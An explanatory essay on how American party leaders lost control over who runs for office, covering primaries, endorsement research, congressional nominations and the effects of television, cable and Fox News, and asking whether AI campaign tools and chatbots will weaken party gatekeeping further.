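# Will AI Further Weaken Party Control over Who Runs for Office?

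## What party gatekeeping is

Most people who win public office in a democracy first win the backing of a party. Each party chooses its candidate before the general election, a process political scientists call candidate selection, or nomination. Party gatekeeping is the power of a party's leaders, officials and allied groups to decide, or at least strongly influence, who that candidate will be. American party leaders have lost much of this power over the past century. Voters now choose most nominees in primary elections, and candidates can reach those voters through television, cable channels and social media without the party's help. The question is whether AI systems, which now write campaign messages and answer voters' questions about candidates, will weaken party control further.

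The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1942 that "he who can make nominations is the owner of the party". Janda's *Centralization of Power* ranks parties around the world on a nine-step scale of how they choose candidates, from a local vote of party supporters to a decision by a national committee. Its data are decades old. Most commonly, a local branch chose the candidate and the national organisation approved the choice. Of the more than 90 parties that Janda could score, only the Democrats and the Republicans in the United States let ordinary supporters choose directly.

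A nomination matters most in a safe seat, where one party is so heavily favoured that its primary in effect decides the election. Most American congressional districts are now safe. Albert and La Raja's *Feeble Gatekeepers*, a book still in draft in 2025, finds that on average only 15 percent of House races over the past six decades ended with a margin under ten points, compared with roughly a third between 1872 and 1958. Few people vote in primaries. In the 2018 midterms, 9.3 percent of the voting-age population voted in Republican primaries and 8.9 percent in Democratic ones, and a candidate can win a crowded primary with 20 or 30 percent of the vote.

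People disagree about whether party professionals should have more say. Brookings' *Voters need help* argues that they can judge whether someone is able to govern, which means building coalitions and working with other politicians, and that they have strong reasons to keep dangerous candidates off the ballot. Billionaires and media figures, who have gained influence as the professionals lost it, bear no responsibility for governing. But the reformers who introduced primaries argued that voters, not leaders, should choose. *The Puzzle of Weak Parties and Strong Partisanship* (Azari, 2019) adds that, in practice, leaders the public distrusts struggle to give themselves a formal role. Americans do not trust the parties, and many in 2016 were willing to believe that the presidential contest was rigged against outsiders. In 2018 the Democrats cut back the role of superdelegates, party figures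 who can vote at the convention for whomever they like.

### Loyal voters, weak organisations

Gatekeeping is different from party loyalty, the habit of voting for one's own party whoever its candidate is. In the United States the two have moved in opposite directions. Loyalty reached a low point in the 1970s and 1980s and has climbed since. *The Rise of Negative Partisanship* (Abramowitz, 2020) found that straight-ticket voting for president and House had reached 89 percent by 2012, breaking a record from 1952. In 2024 only 16 of 435 House districts chose one party for president and another for the House, according to *Only 16 Districts Split the Ticket* (Ellis, 2025). *Macropartisanship Revisited* links the change to a growing dislike of the other side and to the influence national politics now has on every race.

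Many Americans seem to prefer a party without identifying with it. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that a record 45 percent of American adults called themselves independents in 2025. Most of these independents named a party when asked which one they leaned towards, and only 10 percent of all adults leaned towards neither.

Party organisations meanwhile weakened. They compete for volunteers and donors with groups devoted to a single issue or candidate, and Albert and La Raja report that in primaries, outside committees vastly outspend all party committees combined. The Niskanen Center's *The Party Declines* includes Azari's summary that "parties are weak while partisanship is strong".

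Strong party loyalty makes weak gatekeeping matter more, because whoever wins the nomination inherits nearly all of the party's voters. Donald Trump had almost no support from Republican leaders in 2016 until he had enough delegates to win. That November, about 90 percent of people who identified with a party voted for its nominee. Loyalty may also encourage outsiders to run, meaning candidates who seek a nomination without the support of party leaders. Albert and La Raja draw on the political scientists Peter Buisseret and Richard Van Weelden, who argue that outsiders are more likely to enter a primary when the electorate is polarised. Outsiders expect the party's voters to support them if they win the nomination, and leaders hesitate to block them for fear that they will run as third-party candidates and split the vote.

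How weak the parties look depends on whom one counts as part of them. Some scholars count only the formal organisations, such as the national and state committees. Bawn, Cohen, Karol and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* that interest groups and activists control the party, above all by managing nominations, but also by supplying endorsements, campaign workers and cash. On that account, when gun-rights or abortion-rights groups settle a nomination among themselves, the party is still choosing its candidate. Hilton (2019), in *The Path to Polarization*, treats such groups as substitutes for a formal party that has lost capacity and public legitimacy.

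Cooperation with party leaders is the most workable test of whether a group takes part in gatekeeping. A group that joins the leaders in seeking a shared choice takes part, while a group that spends to defeat their choice takes control away from them. But it can be hard to tell which side represents the party, as it was in 2022, when two sitting Republican members of Congress, Mary Miller and Rodney Davis, met in a primary after Illinois redrew its districts. Club for Growth Action, a conservative super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with a candidate), spent more than $2.6 million for Miller and $1.3 million against Davis. Trump, out of office but still the dominant Republican, had endorsed Miller, who won.

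### The work of gatekeeping

Gatekeeping consists of several jobs, and a party can lose one while it keeps another. The first is recruiting, which means persuading promising people to run and others to stay out before any campaign begins. Party committees do this, but so can anyone with money and a political goal. In 2025, allies of President Trump created a super PAC called Kentucky MAGA to find a challenger to Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who had voted against the president's main spending bill.

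Vetting means checking whether would-be candidates are competent, honest and committed to the party before they may use its name. The national approval that Janda found in many parties is a direct form of vetting. American parties have little like it. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, met few obstacles when he entered the Democratic presidential primaries in 2016 and 2020. *Outsourcing Politics* (Issacharoff 2016) describes the 2016 Sanders and Trump campaigns as attempts at a "hostile takeover", of which Trump's succeeded.

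A party can also supply money and campaign staff. For 2024 the law capped what party committees could spend in coordination with a House candidate at between $61,800 and $123,600, and with a Senate candidate at up to $3.7 million, according to CBS News. Committees could spend without limit only if they acted independently of the candidate. The Supreme Court struck down the caps on 30 June 2026, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The decision strengthens party committees in general elections, but it helps leaders only indirectly in primaries, since the prospect of more money later may sway someone who is deciding whether to run. Money also does not guarantee a win. Eric Cantor, then the House majority leader, outspent his challenger Dave Brat by 40 to 1 in a 2014 primary and lost.

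Voters who know little about the candidates rely on party cues, signals such as a party label or an endorsement that let them judge a candidate without further research. In a general election they rely mostly on the label. In a primary every candidate has the same label, so endorsements matter more. In 2024, William Timmons, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, faced the state legislator Adam Morgan in a primary. Trump backed Timmons, and Matt Gaetz, another Republican congressman, backed Morgan. Timmons won with 51.6 percent of the vote. A super PAC also spent nearly $2.3 million on his behalf, so the win cannot be credited to Trump's endorsement alone.

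Leaders also judge which candidates are viable, meaning able to win, and share that judgement with donors and allies. In 1960 many Democratic leaders doubted that a Catholic could be elected president. Leaders still decided the nomination, but they took John F. Kennedy's primary win in West Virginia, an overwhelmingly Protestant state, as evidence that he could be elected.

Building agreement among factions is the job that most requires leaders to act together. In presidential contests much of it happens in the invisible primary, the months before voting when politicians, donors and groups try to agree on a favourite. In 2016 Republican leaders could not agree on a rival to Trump. Democratic leaders did unite behind a candidate in 2024, under unusual time pressure. Jacobson (2025), in *The 2024 Presidential and Congressional Elections*, recounts how congressional leaders and major donors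 pressed Joe Biden to withdraw after a disastrous debate in June, although he had won nearly 99 percent of the delegates. He did so on 21 July and endorsed Kamala Harris, and within about two weeks 99 percent of the delegates had voted for her. Azari argues, however, that Democratic leaders coordinated so well in 2016 that they reinforced the belief that the party rigs its contests.

A party's most direct gatekeeping power is control of the ballot line, the right to decide who appears as its candidate in the general election. Democratic insiders still had this power in 1968, when they nominated Hubert Humphrey for president although he had not competed in any state primary.

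### Three arenas

Albert and La Raja place these powers in three arenas: nominations, campaign finance and the media. Nominations include the rules on who may run and who may vote, along with the informal steering of candidates. Campaign finance covers who can fund a candidate and who can cut off that funding. The media arena covers the channels through which voters hear about candidates, which were once a modest number of news organisations and are now a mass of partisan outlets and personal accounts.

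The losses reinforce one another. A party committee can refuse money to a candidate it dislikes, but that candidate can turn to interest groups or to small donors across the country who give online. Attention on social media brings in those donors, and their donations reward whatever drew the attention, which is often extreme or hostile language. A fairly small group of committed supporters can then decide a low-turnout primary.

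The framework is useful, but the evidence behind it is uneven. The draft has a full chapter on nominations but only outlines money and media, and some of its survey findings about the most active Republican primary voters rest on only 18 people. Other political scientists think insiders keep more power than this account allows. Marty Cohen and colleagues, in *The Party Decides*, and Hans Hassell, in *The Party's Primary*, argue that insiders still shape many results through endorsements and by steering money to favoured candidates. Albert and La Raja agree that this happens but say it works only when the insiders already agree. They also find that Democratic organisations have been readier than Republican ones to intervene in congressional primaries, and better at protecting the candidates they prefer.

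### Where AI comes in

AI-mediated information is political information that an AI system writes, selects, summarises or delivers in conversation. The term covers several things that work quite differently.

A persuasive chatbot is a program that a campaign or advocacy group sets up to argue for a candidate or position. Unlike a television advert, it talks with one voter at a time and can answer that voter's objections. Voters watch or read AI-made adverts and videos as they would any others, but a model generates the words, pictures or voices. These range from cheap substitutes for stock footage to deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did.

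Campaign staff use AI tools to draft fundraising emails, sort lists of voters, research opponents or write speeches, and voters see only the results. These tools most directly affect money and staff, since a candidate who can do this work cheaply needs less help from a party.

General chatbots are the all-purpose assistants that people use for homework or recipes and may also ask how to vote. Their answers depend on the company that trained the model, the sources the model draws on and how the voter words the question, and are not written by any campaign. A chatbot that describes the candidates in a primary in effect gives voters cues, and if it comments on who could win, it also signals viability.

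Some people expect AI to further weaken parties' control over who runs for office, because it gives any outsider cheap access to the skills and voter contact that candidates once needed a party for. Others expect control to become more concentrated, mainly among AI companies and the donors who can afford to use the technology on the largest scale. Sceptics expect little change because they think that political messages of any kind change few votes and that party leaders had already lost most of the control AI could take from them.

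## How party leaders lost formal control of nominations

American party leaders lost formal control of nominations in two stages. States took congressional nominations away from them in the early twentieth century, and they lost control of presidential nominations after 1968, when the Democratic Party rewrote its own rules. Political scientists still dispute how much informal control the leaders kept or later regained, and the answer determines how much they had left to lose when AI arrived.

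### From conventions to primaries

In the late nineteenth century, party members met in local caucuses to choose delegates, who then chose candidates for Congress at conventions. Local leaders usually ran both. Progressive Era reformers saw this as a system for trading favours and pressed states to hold direct primaries instead. By 1918, on Albert and La Raja's count, all but eight states had done so for congressional nominations. A footnote in the same draft gives a faster timeline, in which only Utah, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Connecticut still lacked direct primaries after 1915. Connecticut was the last state to adopt them, in 1955, and no other democracy had tried a similar system.

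Presidential nominations changed much more slowly. From 1840 to 1968, national conventions chose the nominees, and state parties decided how to pick the delegates. According to *Revisiting McGovern-Fraser* (Sánchez 2020), a governor or state committee could appoint delegates, a state or district convention could elect them, or voters could elect them in a primary. Some states held a purely advisory primary, and others combined several methods. By the mid-twentieth century, about a fifth of the states had presidential primaries, according to *Political Parties in Rough Weather* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues 2008), and even there local officials could often control the delegates.

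Under this mixed system, primaries mainly gave party leaders information. President Truman left the 1952 race shortly after finishing second in New Hampshire, and Kennedy's win in West Virginia reassured leaders in 1960. But a candidate still needed the leaders' delegates and usually gathered them before the convention opened. In the last decades of the old system, most nominees won on the first ballot because they and their agents had already travelled the country lining up support. This courtship, which the journalist Arthur Hadley later called the invisible primary, is therefore older than the reforms. Campaigns were shorter, however. Kamarck (2018), in *The Good Old Days*, points out that in Franklin Roosevelt's day "momentum" meant something that happened on the convention floor. By the 1980s, Howard Baker was giving up his Senate seat four years before an election to campaign full-time.

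The 1968 Democratic convention discredited this arrangement. Every state contest that spring had included Eugene McCarthy, Robert Kennedy, or both. Hubert Humphrey entered none and won the nomination while police and protesters fought in the streets of Chicago. Cohen and colleagues argue that party leaders had kept control of nominations through the 1950s and 1960s, rather than gradually losing it to primary voters, but lost legitimacy. Humphrey tried to recover some of that legitimacy by agreeing to a reform commission, then lost the election to Richard Nixon.

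The McGovern-Fraser Commission began work in 1969. It asked state parties to adopt open procedures and choose delegations that fairly represented the party's voters, including women, young people and minorities. States complied largely by replacing caucuses with primaries. By 1976 primary voters chose 73 percent of Democratic delegates, up 35 percentage points from 1968. The Republican process soon became much the same, partly because the new state laws covered both parties.

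Sánchez argues that the reform came from national party leaders who wanted authority over the state parties. They accused the state parties of corruption and presented the national committee as the remedy. In *Cousins v. Wigoda* (1975), the Supreme Court backed the national party's right to decide who could sit at its convention, even when state law conflicted with its decision. Hilton adds that the reformers meant to build a stronger party organisation to go with the new primaries. Their opponents inside the party could not stop the primaries, but they defeated the party-building. The Democrats ended up with mass participation and very little organisation to support it. On this reading, letting voters choose nominees need not by itself have left the party so weak.

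Party leaders felt the effects immediately. George McGovern won the 1972 nomination with almost no support from party officials, and the convention refused to seat Chicago mayor Richard Daley, the best-known party boss in the country. In 1976 the nominee was Jimmy Carter, a former one-term governor of Georgia. "I don't even know Jimmy Carter," said Averell Harriman, a Democratic elder, adding that as far as he knew none of his friends did either.

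### Polsby's prediction and the reply

Nelson Polsby's *Consequences of Party Reform* (1983) argued that factional candidates and outsiders would do well in primaries. Polsby called the old convention a "consensus-forcing institution". A candidate needed support from several factions to win there, so each faction had a reason to settle for someone the others could accept. Primaries remove that reason. A candidate can win a crowded field with the support of an intense minority, and each group does better by backing its own favourite and hoping that he survives the early states.

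Party leaders lost formal control of nominations but mostly kept control in practice for about twenty years. *The Party Decides* (2008), by Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller, tries to explain why, partly by arguing that the strongest candidates in 1972 and 1976 were campaigning as if the old rules still applied. Humphrey sat out key primaries both times, hoping that leaders would find a way to nominate him. Henry Jackson, probably the strongest Democrat in 1976, skipped both Iowa and New Hampshire. Only McGovern and Carter competed everywhere, and by 1980 everyone had learned to do the same.

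Party insiders, who include allied interest groups and activists as well as officeholders, learned to agree on a candidate before the voting started, during what is called the invisible primary. A candidate who must fight fifty state contests in a few months needs volunteers, staff and donors in all of them. Most of the people who can supply these work for the party year after year. If they unite behind one candidate before the voting, the others struggle to compete.

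To test this, the four counted endorsements. *Polls or Pols?* (Karol, Noel and colleagues, 2003), an early report on the project, describes the method. They searched newspapers, political magazines, newsletters and news wires for every public endorsement made before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of the season, and found roughly 300 to 400 per nomination. Some mattered more than others. In 2000, for example, the basketball player Michael Jordan endorsed Bill Bradley, while President Clinton endorsed Al Gore. So the team sorted endorsers into categories such as celebrity, state legislator or sitting president, and asked people who knew politics to rate how much each category mattered. A candidate's score was his or her share of the weighted total.

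For the contests from 1980 to 2000, the correlation between a candidate's share of endorsements and share of the delegates won in primaries was .89, so endorsements alone account for about 79 percent of the variation in delegates. The last Gallup poll before Iowa had a slightly higher correlation, .93. In a regression with both, each extra point of poll share was associated with 0.68 more points of delegate share, and each extra point of endorsement share with 0.60 more. Money added almost nothing once polls and endorsements were included.

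These figures don't show whether endorsements moved the polls or followed them, since a senator may endorse a candidate because that candidate is already ahead. The team therefore compared endorsements and polls early and late in the invisible primary. Shifts in endorsements had about three times as much influence on later polls as shifts in polls had on later endorsements. The 2008 paper extended the analysis to 2004, added media coverage, and found that early endorsements predicted delegates better than polls, money or coverage did. The most predictive endorsements came from outside a candidate's own state, ethnic group or ideological camp, which suggests that broad acceptance mattered more than a loyal following.

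Party insiders united behind one candidate in eight of the nine presidential nomination contests between 1980 and 2000, and their choice won each time. In the other, in 1988, Michael Dukakis won with only a weak lead in endorsements.

Nine contests is a small sample, though, and Cohen and colleagues call their data fragile because it measures small changes between only two points in time. They also concede that luck played some part. Gary Hart led the early polls for 1988 but could not attract endorsements, which fits the theory. A scandal then forced him out of the race, so nobody learned whether insiders could have beaten him in the primaries.

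They finished their paper a few days before the 2008 Iowa caucuses, when Hillary Clinton held about half of the Democratic endorsements. Their "Exhibit A" for continuing party influence was John McCain, a war hero and strong campaigner whose lead had collapsed because, they argued, leading Republicans distrusted him. McCain and Barack Obama then won the nominations. They had already noted that the party's hold looked weaker after 2000. In 2004 Howard Dean, who likened Democratic leaders to cockroaches, had won the invisible primary before losing badly in Iowa. They suggested two explanations for the weaker hold, bad luck and the growth of cable news and the internet.

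### Trump, Biden and the need to agree

Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 was a much larger failure for the theory. He had no record of Republican activism. Party leaders failed to agree on a rival, and Albert and La Raja stress that Trump did not need what the leaders had to offer, since he paid for most of his primary campaign himself and got enormous free media attention. Hillary Clinton, the Democratic insiders' favourite, did win her party's nomination that year, but Bernie Sanders kept her from a majority of delegates until 7 June.

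*Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2016) qualifies the group's earlier argument in *The Party Decides*. It accepts that outsiders and factional candidates had an easier path than they had twenty years before, and attributes this to new political media, a flood of early money and conflict among party factions.

Steger (2016), in *Conditional Arbiters*, argues that insiders matter only when enough of them take part and they converge on a front-runner during the invisible primary. He counted endorsements by leading elected officials in open nominations from 1984 to 2016 and found that fewer took sides, and that they agreed less, than *The Party Decides* had reported. The two data sets differ, so his result does not conclusively refute the book's. He also found that insiders unite more readily when one candidate already has visible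 national support, so they may be lining up behind the likely winner rather than choosing the nominee.

But insiders have sometimes passed over popular candidates, at least before 2000. Karol and colleagues point to Jerry Brown, who led Bill Clinton three to one in early polls for 1992 and then lost to him badly, first in endorsements and then in the primaries. In 1979 Gerald Ford was close behind Ronald Reagan in the polls, but insiders remembered his defeat in 1976 and never rallied to him, and he decided not to run.

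In the 2020 Democratic contest, Joe Biden lost Iowa, New Hampshire and Nevada. Jim Clyburn, the most influential Democrat in South Carolina, endorsed him shortly before that state's primary, and Biden won it easily. Within days Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar quit the race and endorsed him. *Joe Biden's Endorsement Shock and Awe* (Democracy in Action, 2020) reproduces the campaign's count of more than 125 new endorsements on 2 March. The next day, Super Tuesday, Biden won Minnesota and Massachusetts, where he had barely campaigned. Klobuchar's team had run radio ads and sent out volunteers for him in Minnesota.

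Masket (2020), a party scholar, was delighted that Democrats had done in a few days what Republicans had failed to do in all of 2015 and 2016. Noel (2020), who co-wrote the book, was more cautious in *Is the Party Deciding?* He saw good evidence that party support had helped Biden, but noted that insiders were supposed to settle on a candidate before voting began, and three states had already voted. Mother Jones' *Black Voters in South Carolina Chose Joe Biden, Not the Democratic Establishment* (2020) argued that insiders had chosen no one and did nothing until the state's mostly Black Democratic voters had backed Biden. Bloomberg's *How Biden Rebounded* reports that party figures began moving to Biden slightly earlier, after Sanders's big win in Nevada and before South Carolina voted, because they could no longer wait.

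Clyburn endorsed Biden before the South Carolina primary and the flood of other endorsements came after it, so each side is partly right. Biden's recovery suggests that Steger is right about unity but a little too strict about timing. Party insiders who agree on a candidate can still clear the field late, provided that voters have just shown they will accept that candidate. This is much less power than choosing the nominee, and it depended on rivals who were willing to drop out. In 2016, most of Trump's rivals had no such candidate to step aside for.

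Steger (2025), in *Rent-Seeking Political Parties, Competition, and Information*, expects more cooperation at the state and local levels, where party members differ less than they do nationally. If he is right, leaders should have kept more influence over nominations for Congress than for the presidency.

### Congress

Hans Hassell's research supports that expectation. Party committees usually cannot take sides openly in a primary, so he measured their support indirectly. According to Washington Monthly, he counted how many of a candidate's donors had also given to the party's congressional campaign committee, which raises money for its House or Senate candidates. These donors belong to the party's network, and the committee often connects them with candidates. Hassell and Visalvanich report that party support strongly influences who wins congressional primaries, and that parties did not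 discriminate against minority candidates in giving it.

He also asked what kind of candidate insiders prefer. The Intercept (2018) reported that he found both parties backed the more moderate candidate however competitive the general election was, even after he removed incumbents, whom party committees almost always support. If insiders cared only about winning seats, they would back moderates in close races and worry less about safe or hopeless ones.

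Hassell's *The Party's Primary* uses interviews with insiders and candidates to explain how party networks influence nominations. These networks have resources that candidates cannot easily find elsewhere, and much of their influence comes before anyone votes, when they persuade people not to run. In an interview with Matt Grossmann of the Niskanen Center, Hassell discussed the book's claim that party organisations and donor networks still decide the vast majority of congressional primaries. When a leak in 2018 exposed an attempt by Steny Hoyer, then the second-ranking House Democrat, to steer a primary, Hassell thought only the leak was unusual.

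Shared donors are an imperfect measure of party support. Experienced donors like to back winners, so some of the apparent effect of party support may come from the candidate's own strength. But the measure also misses people who dropped out before raising any money, which would make insiders look weaker than they are.

Albert and La Raja give more weight to the limits of insiders' power. Few people vote in primaries. Turnout in midterm primaries reached 40 percent in 1938, began a long decline in 1970 and has rarely passed 20 percent since the mid-1990s. The average number of candidates in House primaries rose from 5.2 in 2010 to 7.3 in 2020. At the 2018 turnout of about 9 percent per party, a candidate who wins a crowded primary with 30 percent of the vote has the support of less than 3 percent of adults.

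In most places, winning the dominant party's nomination is enough to win the seat. More than 90 percent of House seats are now relatively safe for one party, according to Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress*, after a round of redistricting that President Trump started in 2025. Competition has declined in the Senate too, though less. An average of 36 percent of Senate races ended within ten points between 1912 and 1992, compared with 29 percent since then.

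In surveys from 2008 to 2024, 55 percent of Democratic primary voters had a college education, compared with 33 percent of Democrats who did not vote in primaries. Republican primary voters were 18 points more likely than Republican non-voters to give money to politics. Political scientists disagree about whether primary voters also want different policies. Albert and La Raja find them more extreme, especially the most active Republicans, while others, including John Sides, have found little difference from the party's other voters.

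The candidates have changed more visibly, at least among Republicans. Researchers led by Elaine Kamarck classified everyone who ran in the 2022 and 2024 congressional primaries. By 2024, nearly half of the Republicans identified with Trump's movement, and the share of mainstream conservatives had fallen 12 points in two years, to 35 percent. Among Democrats, the mainstream group grew from 56 to 60 percent.

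Hassell shows that candidates with the party network's support usually beat those without it, while his critics show that the network often cannot keep a determined faction out, particularly in a safe Republican seat. Both can be true because they partly answer different questions, and the balance may shift with whoever runs the party. The insiders Hassell studied happened to be moderates, and he warned that "strengthening parties strengthens the hand of those who control parties."

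### What leaders still controlled

By the early 2020s, before AI tools spread through campaigns, party leaders could no longer award nominations. They could still influence the choice informally by recruiting candidates, providing money and staff, and making endorsements. This influence works only while candidates need the leaders' help, and a rich or famous candidate for Congress may not need it.

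Parties can also influence nominations by writing the rules, a power that does not depend on a candidate wanting anything from the party. Caitlin Jewitt, a political scientist who studied presidential nominations from 1976 to 2016, argues that parties kept considerable control this way. National parties, state parties and state governments decide the calendar, who may vote and how votes turn into delegates. When Mitt Romney left the 2008 Republican race on 7 February, he was 424 delegates behind McCain. Jewitt calculated that he would have been 22 ahead if every state had divided its delegates in proportion to the vote, with a 15 percent threshold. Her calculation assumes that voters and candidates would have behaved the same way under that rule, which they might not have.

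Nobody designed those rules to help McCain, and Jewitt finds that rule changes often have unintended effects. Other changes work as intended. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, and Trump recruited an opponent to run against him in 2026. Louisiana used to put all Senate candidates on one ballot open to every voter, so Cassidy could have sought votes from Democrats. Before the election, the Republican legislature limited the party's primary to Republicans and unaffiliated voters. Cassidy came third, with roughly 25 percent of the vote.

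Alaska, by contrast, had adopted a single primary from which the top four candidates advance, whatever their party. Before that change, Republican senator Lisa Murkowski lost her party's primary in 2010 and kept her seat only through a write-in campaign. Under the new system she won again in 2022, after casting the same vote as Cassidy. Few states have followed Alaska. Voters in several rejected similar systems in 2024, and by May 2026 reform groups were fighting bills to shut independents out of party primaries in about a dozen states.

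## What television, cable and social media did to party control

Many accounts of weak parties blame television, cable and social media as well as the rules. A medium's effect is hard to prove because candidates who attract a lot of attention tend to be strong for other reasons and might have won without it. The most convincing studies compare places where a medium arrived earlier, or spread further, for reasons unrelated to politics. But most of these studies measure votes in general elections, while gatekeeping concerns who enters and wins primaries.

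### Television and sitting members

Before television, candidates for Congress depended on newspapers and on local party workers who went door to door. Television let them speak to voters at home without either, and members already in office benefited first. *The Incumbent in the Living Room* (Prior 2006) describes how Congress ran its own recording studios, where a five-minute film cost a member about $12, compared with several hundred dollars at outside union rates. Local stations showed the films for free because federal licensing rules called for public affairs programmes. By one estimate, more than three-quarters of House members had regular programmes back home in 1965. Challengers had nothing similar. The parties kept a small role by giving members yearly allowances for production.

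Prior used this arrangement to help explain why the incumbency advantage, the extra votes a candidate gets for already holding the seat, rose from 2 or 3 percentage points in House elections in the early 1950s to around 8 in the late 1960s. He counted the television stations in each district and matched the counts to national election surveys from 1958 to 1970. Among voters with the least schooling, the chance of voting for the incumbent was 56 percent in a district with no station and 64 percent in a district with three. Voters with an average education showed no difference. Less educated voters also learned more about their representative from television, but nothing more about the challenger.

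He then analyzed official results from about 3,000 contested House races between 1948 and 1970. Television added half a point or less to the incumbent's vote for most of the 1950s, but 2.8 points in 1968. That is about a third of the incumbency advantage in the late 1960s, or a quarter by another common measure.

Prior mostly compared districts with more stations to districts with fewer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. He controlled for district size, region and challenger quality. A better test would follow the same district before and after its first station opened, but redistricting, open seats and uncontested races left too few cases.

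*Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections* (Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder, 2006) used a different comparison. Some Americans live in a media market centred on another state, so their local news covers that state's governor and senators instead of their own. If television helps incumbents, incumbents should do worse in those places. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the effect on Senate and governors' races was small, inconsistent in direction and statistically insignificant.

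Prior objected to an earlier draft on the grounds that nobody could verify how much coverage incumbents got from out-of-state stations in the period he studied. He added that incumbents might dominate the airwaves in those areas anyway, because they could better afford the advertising. Evidence from more recent years weakens the first objection. In *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections*, Moskowitz (2021) found that viewers in in-state markets see far more news about their governor and senators, and know more about them.

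The two results can both be right, since senators and governors are better known than House members and have less to gain from regular local news coverage. But the null result comes from a cleaner comparison, which makes Prior's estimate for the House look more like a plausible upper range than a settled figure. Local news also helps House incumbents less than it once did. *House Members on the News* uses two years of local news transcripts and finds that members now get little coverage outside the general election campaign, and only a marginal advantage over challengers in competitive races. By the mid-2010s, the incumbency advantage in the House had fallen almost to its level before the 1960s.

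Whatever its size, this effect helped officeholders, whom party committees almost always support, and did little for outsiders. It may have weakened the party's hold over its own members, because a representative with a personal following has less reason to fear the leadership. Moskowitz's work supports this more directly. He told the Niskanen Center that voters in in-state markets were two to three points more likely to split their ticket between president and senator, and four to five points more likely to split it between president and governor. These are large effects, because only about 8 or 9 percent of voters split their tickets in those years. Prior notes in *Broadcast Television, Partisanship, and the Incumbency Advantage*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, that party attachment also began to decline in the mid-1960s, just after television had become Americans'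 main source of news. The timing suggests a link, but the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War were also unsettling party loyalties in that decade.

### Momentum and free coverage

Television influenced presidential primaries more through news coverage of who was winning than through advertising. Voters choosing among several members of their own party have weak preferences and little information, so news coverage can sway them. Good Authority's *This 37-year-old book helps the long Democratic primary make sense* (2020), by the political scientist David Hopkins, explains how Nelson Polsby used this reasoning to argue that the reforms of the 1970s had moved power from party leaders to the major news organisations. Reporters compare each result with what they expected, and a candidate who beats expectations gets a burst of favourable coverage just before the next state votes.

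Hopkins applies the argument to 2020. Joe Biden's losses in Iowa and New Hampshire had lowered expectations so far that journalists called his win in South Carolina a comeback, although a month earlier the same win would have seemed unremarkable. Michael Bloomberg's campaign stalled after commentators judged his first debate a failure. Both examples fit Polsby's argument, but other events at the time, including the wave of endorsements for Biden, may also have affected the outcome.

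The best-known attempt to measure momentum is Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff's *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (2010). They used daily polls from the 2004 Democratic race to track how opinion in later states moved when early states reported their results. John Kerry gained support after surprising early wins, mostly from Howard Dean. They estimated that early voters had up to five times as much influence on the outcome as late ones. Their model treats voters as learning about a candidate's quality from the results themselves, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the effect came from the tone of the coverage.

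Donald Trump's coverage in the 2016 Republican primaries is the most cited case of media attention overcoming party leaders' opposition. The New York Times reported in March 2016 that Trump had received free coverage worth almost $1.9 billion, according to the tracking firm mediaQuant, while spending about $10 million on television advertising. Ted Cruz, who finished second, had received coverage worth a little over $300 million. Thomas Patterson of Harvard's Shorenstein Center studied the 2015 coverage of eight major news outlets. He found that Trump received about a third of the coverage of Republican candidates, that most of it was favourable or neutral, and that it began to climb when he was still low in the polls.

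That order of events is evidence against the simplest objection, that reporters were only following the polls. But Trump had been a television celebrity for years, and the same fame could have brought him both cameras and voters. The dollar figure is what the attention would have cost at advertising rates, and nobody can convert it into votes. Nor can anyone observe how Trump would have done in the same primary with ordinary coverage. It is reasonable to believe that free coverage gave him the voter contact that other candidates had to buy, but whether he would have lost without it remains a guess.

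### Cable and the split audience

For a generation, American television offered very little choice. Stations in a given city usually showed their news at the same time, and in 1965 about 40 percent of households with a television watched the early local news on an average weekday. Cable ended that lack of choice. Only 7.6 percent of homes had it in 1970, but in the late 1970s it began to draw viewers away. The audience that had shared a few channels split among many, a change known as media fragmentation.

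Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* argues that media fragmentation changed who pays attention to politics more than what people believe. Many people had watched the news only because nothing else was on. Once they had cable, those who preferred entertainment stopped watching, learned less about politics and voted less, while those who liked news watched more of it. Because the people who dropped out were less partisan, the electorate became more partisan even if nobody changed their mind. Prior used national surveys and his own panel of more than 2,000 people, whom he asked about their viewing preferences and then about politics. This evidence is correlational, and people who prefer entertainment differ from those who prefer news in many ways besides cable.

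If the argument is right, cable should also have left party primaries to a smaller and more committed group. It may have done so, but it cannot have started the decline in primary turnout, which began when few homes had cable.

Studies of Fox News come closer to showing cause and effect. Cable companies added the channel at different times after its launch in 1996, which allowed Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan to compare some 9,000 towns with and without it. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) found that Republicans gained between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points in the presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 where Fox News had become available. *Bias in Cable News* (2017), by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, used the channel's number in the local line-up. Viewers who flick through channels from the bottom stop more often at low numbers, and cable companies had mostly assigned numbers for reasons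 unrelated to local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.3 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewers who choose slanted news and gradually shift towards its views. In the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican presidential vote by about half a point in 2000 and by more than six points in 2008. The larger figure depends heavily on assumptions about how persuasion builds up over time, so it is much less reliable than the measured effect.

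These studies compare votes for Republicans with votes for Democrats, and they show that a cable channel can help a party's nominee, which is no loss to party leaders. Albert and La Raja also claim that partisan channels, talk radio and websites let insurgents build a national audience, raise money from it and ignore the leadership's message. A channel that many Republican voters trust more than the party could help insurgents in this way by choosing which primary candidates to interview and praise, but higher Republican vote shares in November do not show that it did.

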